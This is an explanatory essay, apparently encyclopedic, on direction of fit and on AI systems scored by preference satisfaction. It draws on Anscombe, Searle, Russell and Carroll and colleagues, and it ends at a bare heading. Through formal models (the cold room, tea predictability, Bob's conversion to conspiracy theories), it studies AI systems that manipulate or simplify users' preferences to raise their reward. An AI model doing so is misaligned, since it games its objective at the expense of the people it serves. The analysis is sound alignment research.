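# Direction of fit in preference-satisfying AI: changing the world or changing what people want

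## What it means for the world and a person's preferences to fit

In philosophy, direction of fit is the way a state of mind and the world are supposed to come into agreement. It matters for artificial intelligence because people often think of a helpful AI system as one that satisfies people's preferences, and a system can do that by changing either the world or the preferences. Suppose a person has a banana but wants an apple, and her AI assistant is scored only on how well the fruit she has matches the fruit she wants. The assistant can fetch an apple or get her to want a banana, and its score rises by the same amount either way.

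Most people would call the first assistant helpful and feel uneasy about the second, but the score is no reason to treat them differently. People disagree about whether there is another reason, and describing that disagreement requires a few clearly defined terms.

To have a preference is to want one state of affairs rather than another ("want" and "desire" are used here in the same sense). A preference is satisfied when its content is true of the world, whatever the person knows or feels. If a woman wants to have an apple and a neighbour leaves one in her kitchen while she is out, her preference is satisfied even though she doesn't know it. If an AI assistant instead hands her a banana in a paper bag and tells her it is an apple, she may feel content, but her preference remains unsatisfied. Deceiving her changes what she believes about the fruit but not the fruit itself or what she wants,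 so it is not a third way to make the world and her preference fit.

The assistant in the example has a fit objective, a goal that depends only on how well the world and a person's preferences match, regardless of which of the two changed.

### The shopper and the detective

The standard illustration of direction of fit comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both men do their work properly, their lists will match at the end of the day, and nobody could tell from the words alone which list was whose.

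If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the record. The American philosopher Searle (1975), in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, retold the story with a list of beans, butter, bacon and bread. In his version, a detective who realises that the man bought pork chops where the record has "bacon" can correct the record by replacing the word, but the shopper can't fix his mistake by changing the list when his wife points out that he has brought pork chops instead of bacon.

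Anscombe noted that a shopping list stands in the same relation to a man's basket whether he wrote it himself, as an expression of his intention, or his wife gave it to him, as an order. The same applies to an assistant acting on somebody's preferences, which is in the position of a shopper with another person's list.

Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she used the list as a comparison for practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions without observing them. The phrase comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who did not apply it to beliefs and desires. In *How to Talk*, Austin (1953) imagined a simple language for sorting numbered samples into types, with sentences such as "1227 is a rhombus". One speaker has sample 1227 and looks for the name that fits it. Another has the name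 "rhombus" and looks for a sample that fits it. Both end up saying the same true sentence, but they differ in what they started with and what they had to find, just as fitting a nut with a bolt differs from fitting a bolt with a nut.

Austin used the phrase "direction of fit" to distinguish ways of asserting something. Searle extended it to other speech acts (things people do in speaking), such as ordering and promising. In his terms, statements and descriptions have a word-to-world direction of fit, because the words are supposed to match how things are. Requests, commands and promises have a world-to-word direction, because the world is supposed to come to match the words. Searle identified twelve ways in which speech acts differ and ranked direction of fit among the three most important.

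Philosophers of mind use the same labels for mental states. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, and a desire has a world-to-mind direction. "Mind-to-world" is short for "mind to fit world", so the side named first is the one that should change. This is easy to get backwards, and the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone admitted to trouble remembering it, according to *Against representations with two directions of fit*. The paper also extends the idea to artefacts. A speed-limit sign gives guidance, while a speed indicator is meant to show a car's actual speed. If both read 50 while a car goes past at 60, the driver should slow down to match the sign, but the indicator should be repaired to match the car's speed.

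### A test without mistakes in it

Anscombe's contrast depends on the notion of a mistake, and so on which side ought to change. Michael Smith wanted to describe what beliefs and desires actually do. His test goes back to Smith (1987), *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. In the later wording that Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, a belief that p, where p is any claim about the world, tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that p is false. A desire that p tends to survive the same perception and disposes the person to bring p about.

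Suppose a woman believes there is an apple in a bowl. She looks, sees a banana instead, and stops believing it. If she had wanted an apple to be there, she would still want one after seeing the banana, and might go to the shop to get it. The belief and the desire have the same content, but the same evidence affects them in opposite ways. Smith offered this test as a rough one, about tendencies, and Sobel and Copp quote it to argue that neither it nor its rivals can explain what distinguishes beliefs from desires.

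The choice between the two readings, one about what states of mind do and the other about what ought to give way, matters in the case of the woman with the banana. By Smith's test, her desire for an apple will probably last if she merely sees that she does not have one, but someone could still change it. An assistant that persuades her to want a banana instead is not a counterexample to Smith, because she lost her desire under outside pressure and not simply from seeing that she had no apple. The test also does not, by itself, give grounds for objecting to what the assistant did.

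A complaint needs the other reading, which concerns what should change. Sobel and Copp cite a formulation by Mark Platts, who did not himself endorse the view, on which beliefs should change to fit the world and the world, crudely, should change to fit desires. Many desires, such as a wish for revenge, ought not to be satisfied, so the rule can hardly apply to every desire. A more careful version is conditional. If someone sets out to remove a mismatch for the sake of the desire, they should change the world. This version leaves open whether to help at all, but the shopper can still use it to decide where to put his effort.

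### Matching has no direction

Austin made the central point in a footnote: "If X matches Y, Y matches X," but "if I match X to Y, I do not match Y to X". The relation of matching is symmetric, but the act of making one thing match another is not, because the person doing it takes one thing as given and adjusts the other.

In Anscombe's story of the shopper and the detective, let *l* be what is on the paper and *b* what is in the basket, and let *m*(*l*, *b*) equal 1 when the two agree and 0 when they do not. Both men have to make *m* equal 1, but the shopper takes *l* as given and chooses *b*, while the detective takes *b* as given and chooses *l*. Their tasks differ only in which quantity is fixed, and *m*, which is the same function for both, does not specify that.

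*Against representations with two directions of fit* reaches the same result from a definition. It defines a match between a representation and the world as identity of content, so a representation with the content p matches the world when p is the case. This definition doesn't mention which of the two was adjusted to fit the other. The two directions of fit differ only when there is a mismatch, in whether the representation or the world has to change.

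A fit objective contains the function *m* and no instruction about which side to hold still. For the woman and her fruit, the possible outcomes are these:

| | She has an apple | She has a banana |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants an apple** | match | mismatch |
| **She wants a banana** | mismatch | match |

She begins in the upper right-hand corner. Fetching an apple moves her one square to the left, and changing her taste moves her one square down. Both squares are matches, so they get the same value under a score that counts only matches. An assistant that did both would score lower, because fetching the apple and converting her to bananas would land her in the lower left-hand corner, which is another mismatch. *Against representations with two directions of fit* makes this argument in general form, using the example of bananas in a shopping basket: if both sides change to remove a discrepancy,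 a new discrepancy appears, both must change again, and so on without end. One side has to stay fixed while the other changes to match it, but the fit objective doesn't specify which.

The woman's desire has a definite direction of fit, but that direction can get lost in the assistant's goal. She wants an apple, not agreement between her fruit and her wishes, whereas the assistant's goal is that agreement. Like any goal, it has a world-to-mind direction of fit, in that the assistant is to change the world until the goal is met. But for the assistant, "the world" includes the woman and her wishes. Her own efforts took her desire for an apple as given, while the assistant can meet its goal by changing that desire. If its goal had simply been that she have an apple, changing her mind would not have helped achieve it.

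The same choice arises in ethics, independently of AI. Desire satisfactionism is the theory that a person's life goes better when the world is, in some respect, the way she desires it to be. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, observes that this can be achieved by changing the world to match the desire or by changing the desire to match the world, and that people usually have only the first in mind. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, finds the same two strategies open to preference utilitarianism, the doctrine that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. She adds that standard preference utilitarianism has concentrated on changing the facts. Any goal stated only as the satisfaction of preferences therefore leaves open whether to change the world or the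 preferences, even if the AI pursuing it is carefully programmed.

### The fruit, the wanting and the record

An assistant can change the world, a person's preferences, or its own model of those preferences. It is easy to confuse the model with the other two. No assistant can observe directly what a person wants, so it has to estimate her preferences from what she says, buys or clicks on, and this estimate is its model. From now on, "the world" means everything apart from her preferences, which includes the fruit but not her wanting it.

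An assistant's model of a user's preferences is a belief about what the user wants, so it has a belief's direction of fit and should change to match those preferences. Suppose a woman wants an apple, but the assistant has recorded that she wants a pear. When she sends the pear back, the assistant ought to correct its estimate, just as a detective would correct a mistake in his record of what she bought. Her preferences haven't changed. A report that a system "updated the user's preferences" can mean only that the system corrected its estimate in this way, which is ordinary learning. It can also mean that the user wanted something different after using the system.

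The two can be hard to tell apart from her purchases alone. If the woman buys bananas for a month, the model will raise its estimate of how much she likes them. But she would make the same purchases in several different cases. She may have liked bananas all along and the first estimate was poor, the assistant may have led her to like them, or the shop may have run out of apples and she would still choose them if they were available.

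Tampering with the model is a separate fault. An assistant might enter "banana" in its record with no evidence. If it calculates its score from the record, the score goes up, but the woman still wants an apple and still has a banana. Searle's shopper would be doing much the same if he rubbed out "bacon" on his wife's list: the list would match the basket, but she would still want bacon. If he had instead talked her into preferring pork chops, the basket would match what she really wants. This case is harder because no record is false at the end. The problem of direction of fit in a preference-satisfying AI is about the first two items, the world and the preferences, and it would remain even if the assistant's model were perfectly accurate.

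Researchers who study the problem in actual systems use three terms from machine learning. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number, the reward, to what happens at each step. A policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation. The horizon is the number of future steps over which the system adds up its reward. For the assistant, the reward could be 1 at each step when the woman has the fruit she wants and 0 otherwise. Going to the shop is one policy and working on her tastes is another. Training searches for a policy with a high total reward. How the two policies compare depends partly on the horizon, since a taste for bananas may take weeks to instil and brings no reward until then.

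## Why an AI scored on fit gains by changing people

An assistant that is good at raising its score on a fit objective will change a person's preferences whenever that is easier than changing the world. It would do this for the same reason it would take a shorter route to the shop, and it doesn't have to dislike or misunderstand her.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the same explanation in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). He writes that an intelligent machine might deliberately set out to modify people's preferences "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". This assumes that machines can change preferences, which he thinks is hardly in doubt, because every experience modifies a person's preferences a little and machines modify people's experiences. It also assumes that changing preferences is sometimes a more efficient way to satisfy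 them than changing the world. That depends on how much effort each change takes, as a small model shows.

### A cold room

Suppose an assistant runs the heating in a house where the room is at 12 degrees and the occupant wants 24. Call the room's temperature *w* and the temperature she wants *p*, so the gap between them is 12. The assistant can warm the room or talk her into liking a cooler one, and either takes effort. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

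(*w* − *p*)² + *a*(change in *w*)² + *b*(change in *p*)²

The first term is a penalty for mismatch. The numbers *a* and *b* set how heavily the formula penalizes moving the room and moving her. Because the changes are squared, doubling a change quadruples its penalty. The formula has no term for whether the room or she ought to move.

Let heating be expensive and persuasion cheap, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1. Write *x* for the degrees by which the room rises, *y* for the degrees by which her preference falls, and *g* for the gap that remains, so that *g* = 12 − *x* − *y*. At the minimum, a little more of either change must save exactly as much as it costs. A little more heating reduces the mismatch penalty at the rate 2*g* and adds effort at the rate 2*ax*, so *g* = *ax*. The same reasoning for persuasion gives *g* = *by*. Therefore

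*ax* = *by*, or *x*/*y* = *b*/*a*

and the two sides move in inverse proportion to their costs. Persuasion is ten times cheaper here, so her preference moves ten times as far as the room does. Since *x* = *g* and *y* = 10*g*, the original gap of 12 equals *g* + *g* + 10*g*, and *g* is 1. The room rises by 1 degree to 13, her preference falls by 10 degrees to 14, and a gap of 1 degree remains.

If her preference stays at 24 degrees, the assistant can only heat. It warms the room by 6 degrees to 18 and stops, leaving it 6 degrees below her preference.

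The total penalty is 12 when the assistant may persuade her and 72 when it may not, so the 13-degree room is much better by the formula. But that room is 11 degrees colder than she originally wanted, while the other is only 6 degrees colder. An assistant that only persuaded her and never used the heating would have a total penalty of about 13.1, almost as good as the best possible. With these numbers, warming the room hardly affects the score.

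Raising the penalty on persuasion shrinks the effect without removing it. With *b* = 10, the room rises by 5.7 degrees and her preference still falls by about 0.6. This is partly because the penalties are squared, so the first small step of persuasion adds nearly nothing to the total. If the penalty were a flat amount per degree instead, the assistant would leave her preference alone once that amount passed 12. The room would then be at 18 with a gap of 6, and closing the gap slightly further would reduce the penalty for misfit at a rate of 12 per degree. So a fit objective does not guarantee persuasion, but in this model only the penalty on persuasion prevents it. A designer could add a penalty for the wrong done to her by persuading her, but it would have to be based on some view about what should change.

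### What the score counts

The occupant of the cold room has one preference, and its mismatch is easy to measure, but a real person has many preferences, and somebody has to decide how to add them up. Suppose a person has five preferences, two of them satisfied, and an AI can do one of three things for her.

| | Number satisfied | Share satisfied | Number unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 2 | 40% | 3 |
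| **Satisfy one more preference** | 3 | 60% | 2 |
| **Delete the three unsatisfied preferences** | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| **Add ten trivial preferences, all satisfied** | 12 | 80% | 3 |

Satisfying one more preference improves the score on each of these measures, so any of them could be mistaken for a measure of help. But satisfying a preference is never the AI's best option. If the score is the number of satisfied preferences, the AI does best by giving the person ten new wants that the world already meets, such as wanting the kitchen clock to go on ticking. Deleting preferences gains it nothing. If the score is the number of unsatisfied preferences, with fewer being better, adding wants gains it nothing and deleting the unsatisfied ones is ideal. A person who wanted nothing would count as a complete success. If the score is the share of preferences satisfied, both kinds of change improve it,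 and deletion improves it more.

Weighting preferences by strength deals with the ticking clock case, because ten weak wants would add very little. But the AI could then raise its score by strengthening wants that are already satisfied, or by creating one powerful craving for something easy to provide. Another fix is to score every outcome by the five preferences she started with. Adding or deleting preferences would then gain the AI nothing, and the designer would have decided that those original preferences are the ones that count.

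### Why simpler people score higher

An AI can gain by making a person's preferences easier to guess, even if this doesn't reduce their number or the resources needed to satisfy them.

Suppose a man wants tea on half of all days and coffee on the rest, with no pattern that anyone could learn. His assistant has to make the drink before he comes downstairs. Whether it always makes tea, always makes coffee or tosses a coin, it will be right on about 15 days out of 30. If he always wanted tea, it could be right on all 30.

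More generally, if he wants tea with probability *q*, the assistant's best guess is whichever drink is more likely, and it will be right with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger. That probability is lowest when *q* is one half and rises as *q* moves in either direction. If the assistant pushes him from 50 to 70 per cent tea, it gets six more drinks right a month, and pushing him to 70 per cent coffee has the same effect. Its score rises when his choices vary less, whichever drink he comes to favour, even though both drinks are in the kitchen and he was already easy to please.

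Russell makes this argument about the systems that choose what people see on social media. Such systems typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. Russell argues that a system does better at this by making users' preferences more predictable than by just learning what they like and showing it, because it can then supply items they will very probably click on. The program can do this without any concept of persuasion, just by keeping whatever has led to more clicks, including clicks people make after earlier items have changed them.

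Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the pressure towards predictability becomes a pressure towards extremes. The tea arithmetic supports only the pressure towards predictability. A reader who clicks on every article about roses is as predictable as any extremist and raises the score just as much. Whether extreme users really are easier to predict is an empirical question. Russell considers that die-hard centrists may also reliably click on certain articles, but finds it hard to imagine what those would be. He also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, a large claim that needs historical evidence as well as an argument about incentives.

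### When preferences change along the way

The cold room example involves a single decision. A system that interacts with someone for months changes her a little at each step, so its later rewards come from a slightly different person.

The usual mathematical description of such a system is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state when the system takes an action in the present one, and a reward function. There is only one reward function, so the standard of success never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, remove that restriction. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

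- *S*, the set of states of the world.
- Θ, the set of states of mind a person can be in, each written θ.
- *A*, the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*, the rule giving the probability of the next *s* and the next θ, given the present *s*, the present θ and the AI's action.
- *R*, a family of reward functions, one for each θ, which gives the value a person in that state of mind puts on a step from one state of the world to the next.

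A state of mind θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The AI's action can change θ through *T*, and under *R* the same person can value the same event differently at different times. The five parts together describe everything that can happen and how each version of the person would evaluate it, but they don't determine whose evaluations the AI should add up.

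Treating the state of mind as part of the world turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, but Carroll and colleagues argue that someone still has to decide which θ determines the reward at each step. The most obvious choice is the person's state of mind at that step, but this has consequences that few people would accept.

Their example is a man called Bob. At every step an AI can either expose him to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that condition. These are the values he puts on the AI's action:

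| | AI shows him conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob in his natural state** | −100 | 10 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | 100 | −100 |

The values for doing nothing come from a companion example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. In it, an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise, and she dislikes the nudging until it has energised her.

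Suppose the AI maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, in which Bob's state of mind at each step evaluates that step. Writing θ(*t*) for his state of mind at step *t* and *H* for the horizon, the AI maximises the sum, from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1, of

*R*(θ(*t*), *s*(*t*), *a*(*t*), *s*(*t* + 1))

Bob starts in his natural state. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later step. If it does nothing, it gains 10 at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing him conspiracy theories scores 0. Over three steps, the scores are 30 and 100, and over ten steps they are 100 and 800. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

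Bob in his natural state would value the ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000, because he would not want to see them even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob would value them at 1,000 and would value ten steps of being left alone at −1,000. No policy is best by both standards, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous. The real-time total adds one evaluation by the natural Bob to nine by the converted Bob.

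Final reward scores the whole course of events by the person's state of mind at the end, so θ(*H*) replaces θ(*t*) in every term of the sum. This has some appeal because people often understand an experience better afterwards, but it also means the AI no longer loses reward for the first, unwilling step. Even with a horizon of one step, the AI earns 100 for converting Bob, because the new Bob approves of the conversion, and 10 for doing nothing.

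Real-time and final reward can both lead to an outcome that the person sincerely likes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although the Alice who gave the instruction might have been horrified.

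Some existing training methods resemble these two objectives. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to training a recommender system by reinforcement learning, because the system counts each click as it happens and the click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. They compare final reward to the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it, when it has already had whatever effect it has on them. Both comparisons rest on idealised assumptions, for instance that the system's data reveal the user's state of mind. Without these assumptions, a learned reward function would probably mix many people's evaluations from many different moments, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this would be any safer.

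### Whether the numbers are rigged

A sceptic could say that Bob's case depends on the figures. If he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, he should have given that outcome a value much lower than −100, low enough to outweigh all the later gains. And if −100 is correct, perhaps converting him is for the best.

Carroll and colleagues answer the first half by letting both versions of Bob adjust their figures. If the natural Bob may lower his until conversion is no longer worthwhile, the converted Bob may raise his until it is worthwhile again, and the adjustments will never end. The second half assumes that a unit of reward means the same in both states of mind, so that 100 for one Bob offsets −100 for the other. Philosophers and economists have long disputed such comparisons, both between people and between one person's earlier and later selves.

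Another of their examples involves no disagreement between the person's two states of mind. In both, he would always rather the AI left him alone. In the original state he values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the influenced state he values them at 25 and 20. An AI that leaves him alone for ten steps scores 50. An AI that influences him for the first nine steps and leaves him alone at the tenth scores 0 at the first step, 20 at each of the next eight and 25 at the last, for a total of 185. The influence has made him score both options more generously, by 20 points each. Anyone who thinks the higher scores reflect real happiness can still defend the AI, but they can't say that it is doing what he prefers.

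### When influence pays in the long run

Carroll and colleagues say an AI influences a person if the likely course of her states of mind differs from what it would have been had the AI done nothing throughout. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences her. This definition doesn't require a motive, so it covers even side effects. If an AI were rewarded only for acting at random, and random actions happened to shift people's preferences, that objective would have an influence incentive.

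Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward must have one. The setting is simple. There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance. The person begins in state of mind θ₀, and one particular action, taken in a situation the AI can reach, puts her in θ₁, from which she can't return. Write *r*(π, *s*, θ) for the average reward per step that policy π earns over an endless future, starting from the world state *s* and the state of mind θ. Let *s*₀ be the starting state of the world and *s*′ the state just after the influence. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

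*r*(π, *s*′, θ₁) − max *r*(π₀, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive number ε, where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change her state of mind, then real-time reward has an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the changed person would be a better source of reward on average than the unchanged one could ever be, a sufficiently far-sighted AI will change her.

An AI scored on fit gains by changing people because it loses reward only while it makes the change, and then gains at every later step. Suppose the woman with the banana wants a fresh apple every day, but the shop closes on Sundays. An assistant that goes shopping satisfies her six days a week. It also has an unlimited supply of bananas, and could teach her to want them. The lessons take three weeks, in which it gets no reward, but after that it satisfies her every day. It gives up 18 days' reward during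 the lessons and regains one a week, so the two policies are level after 21 weeks, at 126 days each. Over any longer period, the assistant scores higher by changing her taste, even though it could have kept bringing her what she wanted six days a week for the rest of her life.

A larger cost or a smaller weekly gain would only delay the break-even point. If the gain per step stays above some ε > 0, the total gain will eventually exceed any fixed cost.

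The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who recovers when the AI does nothing, so his case needs the direct count given above. It also assumes that the changed person yields more reward on average. Influence that makes people harder to please fails this condition and scores worse over a longer horizon. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, misleading headlines win clicks now but leave users disillusioned later, so using them scores well only over a short horizon. The theorem is about which policies score highest, and whether training finds those policies has to be tested on trained systems.

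### Would an uncertain AI ask instead?

To address the risk that a machine's goals are wrong, Russell proposes that it should aim at what people prefer, start out uncertain what that is, and learn it from their choices. He expects such a machine to ask permission, act cautiously when guidance is unclear, and let people switch it off. So it is reasonable to hope that this kind of AI would ask people what they want instead of changing it.

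For the man with his tea or coffee, the hope is largely justified. If the assistant can ask him every morning, it will be right every day and gain nothing by making him simpler. If each question lowers its score by a tenth of a correct drink, it scores 27 a month by asking, compared with 30 if he always wanted tea. The advantage of simplifying him has fallen from 15 drinks to 3.

In the cold room, the assistant knew from the start that the occupant wanted 24 degrees, and it still scored best by persuading her to want 14. Asking her can establish what she prefers now, but the incentive came from the fact that her preferences could be changed. Uncertainty may add to that incentive, because an AI that is unsure what someone wants can become just as certain by creating a want it already knows how to satisfy as by finding out what the person wants.

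*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a formal model of an uncertain machine that learns a person's reward function by watching her, leaves out the possibility that the machine changes what she wants, because her reward function stays fixed. In the discussion attached to *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, one participant relays the criticism that the model may be unable to represent manipulative actions, and suggests that this is a minor failing, since an AI can hardly be expected to work out what people want if they can't do so themselves. That argument doesn't cover the woman in the cold room, who knew exactly what she wanted but could be persuaded to want something else. *Reward function learning the value function* puts the distinction better, by contrasting a learning process that the learner can influence with looking up what is right on a "read-only list". If people's preferences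 were on such a list, an uncertain machine would have to learn them because it couldn't change them.

Carroll and colleagues, including Russell himself, assume that the AI already knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change it. The difficulty remains, and they conclude that it is inherent in changing preferences, not a result of uncertainty about them. Bob would say no if the AI asked him before doing anything, but after a single exposure he would say yes and keep saying yes. An AI that asked at the outset and kept to the answer would leave him alone, but only because somebody had decided that his first answer is binding, which doesn't follow from being unsure what he wants.

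Russell says that machines should implement "the current preferences of current humans" and respond as those preferences change, so that nobody's values are fixed. He could mean that each moment should be judged by the preferences people have at that moment. An AI planning far ahead would then be maximising something very like real-time reward, which would give it a direct reason to change what people want. Russell could also mean that the AI should plan the whole future by people's present preferences and revise the plan when those change. The AI would then have no such direct reason to change them, but it might act against what people will want later. On either reading, the AI could be as uncertain about people's preferences as Russell wants.

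He doesn't claim otherwise. He distinguishes preference update, in which someone learns more about what she already prefers, from preference change. Asking is well suited to the first. He says it isn't clear, in the second case, whether the preferences a person has when the decision is made should prevail, or those she will have during and after its effects. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said once he heard the Sirens, and they were right to follow his earlier order. But people's views about medical treatment often change dramatically after they fall seriously ill, and it is much less obvious that a doctor should hold a patient to what he said when he was well.

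One could also make the AI uncertain about this and have it learn which of their own preferences people want it to follow. Russell similarly suggests that machines should learn what people think about the processes that change preferences. This is a better question for the AI to ask, but an AI that can change what Bob thinks about conspiracy theories can perhaps also change what he thinks about being changed. His answer will then again depend on when the AI asks him.

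## The view that changing preferences can be as good as changing the world

Suppose a woman has a banana but wants an apple. Persuading her to want the banana is a poor substitute for fetching her an apple only if it does her less good. Some philosophers, called desire satisfactionists, deny that it must do her less good. They hold that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. In *Preferences*, Fehige and Wessels (1998) profess the belief that "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences", while admitting that some people now think it unsound and old-fashioned.

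If this view is right, going to the shop for an apple does the woman no more good than persuading her to want the banana, provided she comes to want the banana as much as she wanted the apple. Anyone who thinks going to the shop is better has to add something to this idea of welfare and explain where that addition comes from.

### What is good about getting what one wants

The claim that value comes from preferences can mean two things. Suppose people want the rainforest to survive for its own sake, and it does. What is valuable could be that they get what they want, or it could be the forest's survival. Rabinowicz (1996) gives this example in *Värde grundat på preferens* and credits his Uppsala colleague Jan Österberg with noticing the distinction first. In *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg, 1996), Österberg defends the first answer and Rabinowicz the second.

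Österberg's answer is the match view. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2018) rejects this view but defines it clearly. On the match view, the most basic good for a person is a compound state of affairs in which she desires something and the thing she desires is the case. An unwanted apple is not such a compound, and neither is an unfulfilled wish for an apple. Wanting and having an apple is one, and wanting and having a banana is another. If the two desires are equally strong, the two compounds are equally good.

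Van Weelden finds one argument for the match view in Österberg and others. It assumes, as many philosophers do, that a thing's intrinsic value, the value it has in itself, depends only on what the thing is like. An apple in a woman's kitchen is the same apple whether or not she wants it, so her wanting it can't give it intrinsic value. But the compound includes her wanting the apple, so its value can depend on her desire without depending on anything outside it. Van Weelden replies that welfare is always value for somebody, and it is hardly surprising if a thing's value for her depends on its relation to her. This seems right, and it means the argument relies on an assumption about intrinsic value, which is a different kind of value from welfare.

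Rabinowicz and Österberg also connect the match view with the idea of a benevolent spectator, who steps back from his own concerns and wishes everybody well without necessarily wanting what they want. A man who doesn't care about rainforests can still be glad for people who do. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) doubt that stepping back leads to the match view. They ask why a spectator who cares nothing for what people want should still care that they get it. They think the view more plausibly comes from the idea that welfare consists in satisfied preferences, and van Roojen (1996) also thinks this idea motivates its supporters. If so, the match view is about as plausible as that idea and will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

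### A bad singer and a honeymoon

Zinke distinguishes three versions of preference utilitarianism. Under radical world-directed utilitarianism, an action is good if and only if it maximises the satisfaction of the preferences people actually have. Under radical preference-directed utilitarianism, the only satisfaction that counts comes from changing preferences to fit the facts. Under liberal preference utilitarianism, both kinds count equally.

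She quickly dismisses the preference-directed version, because if Ben is starving and somebody can feed him without frustrating anyone else's preferences, feeding him is surely good. To decide between the other two versions, she looks for cases where changing a preference seems right.

Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star, but her voice is terrible and lessons won't help. If her parents want her preferences to be satisfied, they have to change them. They could encourage her to take up painting or sport, or perhaps introduce her to punk. Years later, Ann and Ben are planning their honeymoon. She wants to go to the mountains and he prefers the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so one of them will be disappointed wherever they go. If a friend persuades Ann to prefer the sea, both can have what they want. Under world-directed utilitarianism, changing Ann's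 preferences does no good in either case.

The singer case is persuasive partly because Ann will probably be miserable when her career fails, and an early interest in painting would spare her that. This reason has little to do with whether her preferences match the world. Suppose instead that she would stay happy all her life, still expecting a record company to call. Her preference would be just as unsatisfied, so the liberal view would give her parents the same reason to change it, but the case for doing so looks much weaker. The honeymoon case is a better test because the couple know about their conflict and want it to go away. But it leaves open whom the friend should persuade. Persuading Ben to prefer the mountains would satisfy as many preferences as changing Ann's mind, so the liberal view implies that the friend should persuade Ann if that is easier.

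Zinke also has an argument that doesn't depend on the cases. The principle that satisfying preferences is valuable is immediately appealing. Restricting it to preferences people already have makes it more complicated, and it loses that appeal. World-directed utilitarians therefore need to explain why existing preferences take priority over ones people could acquire.

### Preferences about being changed

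Ann may want to be a pop star and also want nobody to talk her out of it. Zinke says she very strongly prefers that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. If people have many strong higher-order preferences like these, changing what they want will usually frustrate some of those preferences, and total preference satisfaction will rarely go up.

Zinke replies that the preferences only have to change in the right order, starting with the highest. Ann's parents should first get her to stop minding interference and then interest her in painting, so that the second step frustrates no preference she still has. If there were no highest level, they would have to change all the relevant preferences at once. A wish that nobody interfere with any of one's preferences, including this one, would still cause trouble, because nobody can change it without going against it. Zinke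 points out that satisfying everything else might outweigh this single frustration.

Her main reply depends on when a preference counts. Van Weelden discusses Elon, who wants humans to colonise Mars but has stopped wanting it by the time they do. Some supporters of the match view require a desire to exist at the same time as the thing desired, and others don't. If the two must coexist, Ann's objection stops counting as soon as she loses it, and Zinke's reply works. If they needn't, Ann's wish at fifteen that nobody ever change her ambition can still count against her parents afterwards, just as Elon's old wish can still count in favour of the colony. Her parents would then have to show that something outweighs her objection, and couldn't claim to have avoided it.

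Even with the requirement, the reply shows only that the theory allows the change. A neuroscientist who wanted to remove Zinke's wish to stay alive would first remove her wish to keep it. Judged by satisfied preferences, this first step makes sense because it avoids frustrating her wish to keep the other one. Yet it seems worse than ignoring her objection, because it also takes away her ability to object.

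### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke takes another objection more seriously. She imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then creates the strongest possible preference for everything that happens to be true. If the Amazon contains an even number of fish and the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the person will passionately want both to be true. If somebody plugs Ben in while he is starving, he will want to be starving.

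If everybody were plugged in, they would all want the world to be exactly as it is, and total satisfaction would be as high as it could be for the people who exist. Liberal preference utilitarianism therefore requires people to plug in themselves and everybody else. Zinke finds this hard to accept, at least most of the time. She tells readers who don't mind it that they seem to be liberal preference utilitarians and will find nothing of interest in the rest of her paper.

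Such desires might not last. Brännmark (1998), in *Deltagarmodellen för preferensutilitarism*, imagines a device that implants preferences by stimulating the brain. Few people adore Haydn's Paris symphonies while caring nothing for his other works or for any other music. Brännmark expects an isolated preference of this kind to disappear almost as quickly as the device put it in, because it is unconnected to the person's other preferences. He may be right, but this is a problem for whoever builds the machine. A working version would have to replace most of a person's outlook so that her new desires supported one another, and that is unlikely to make it more attractive. Zinke thinks it would not help to let the machine change only the content of existing preferences, without creating new ones.

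### Whether a satisfied preference is better than none

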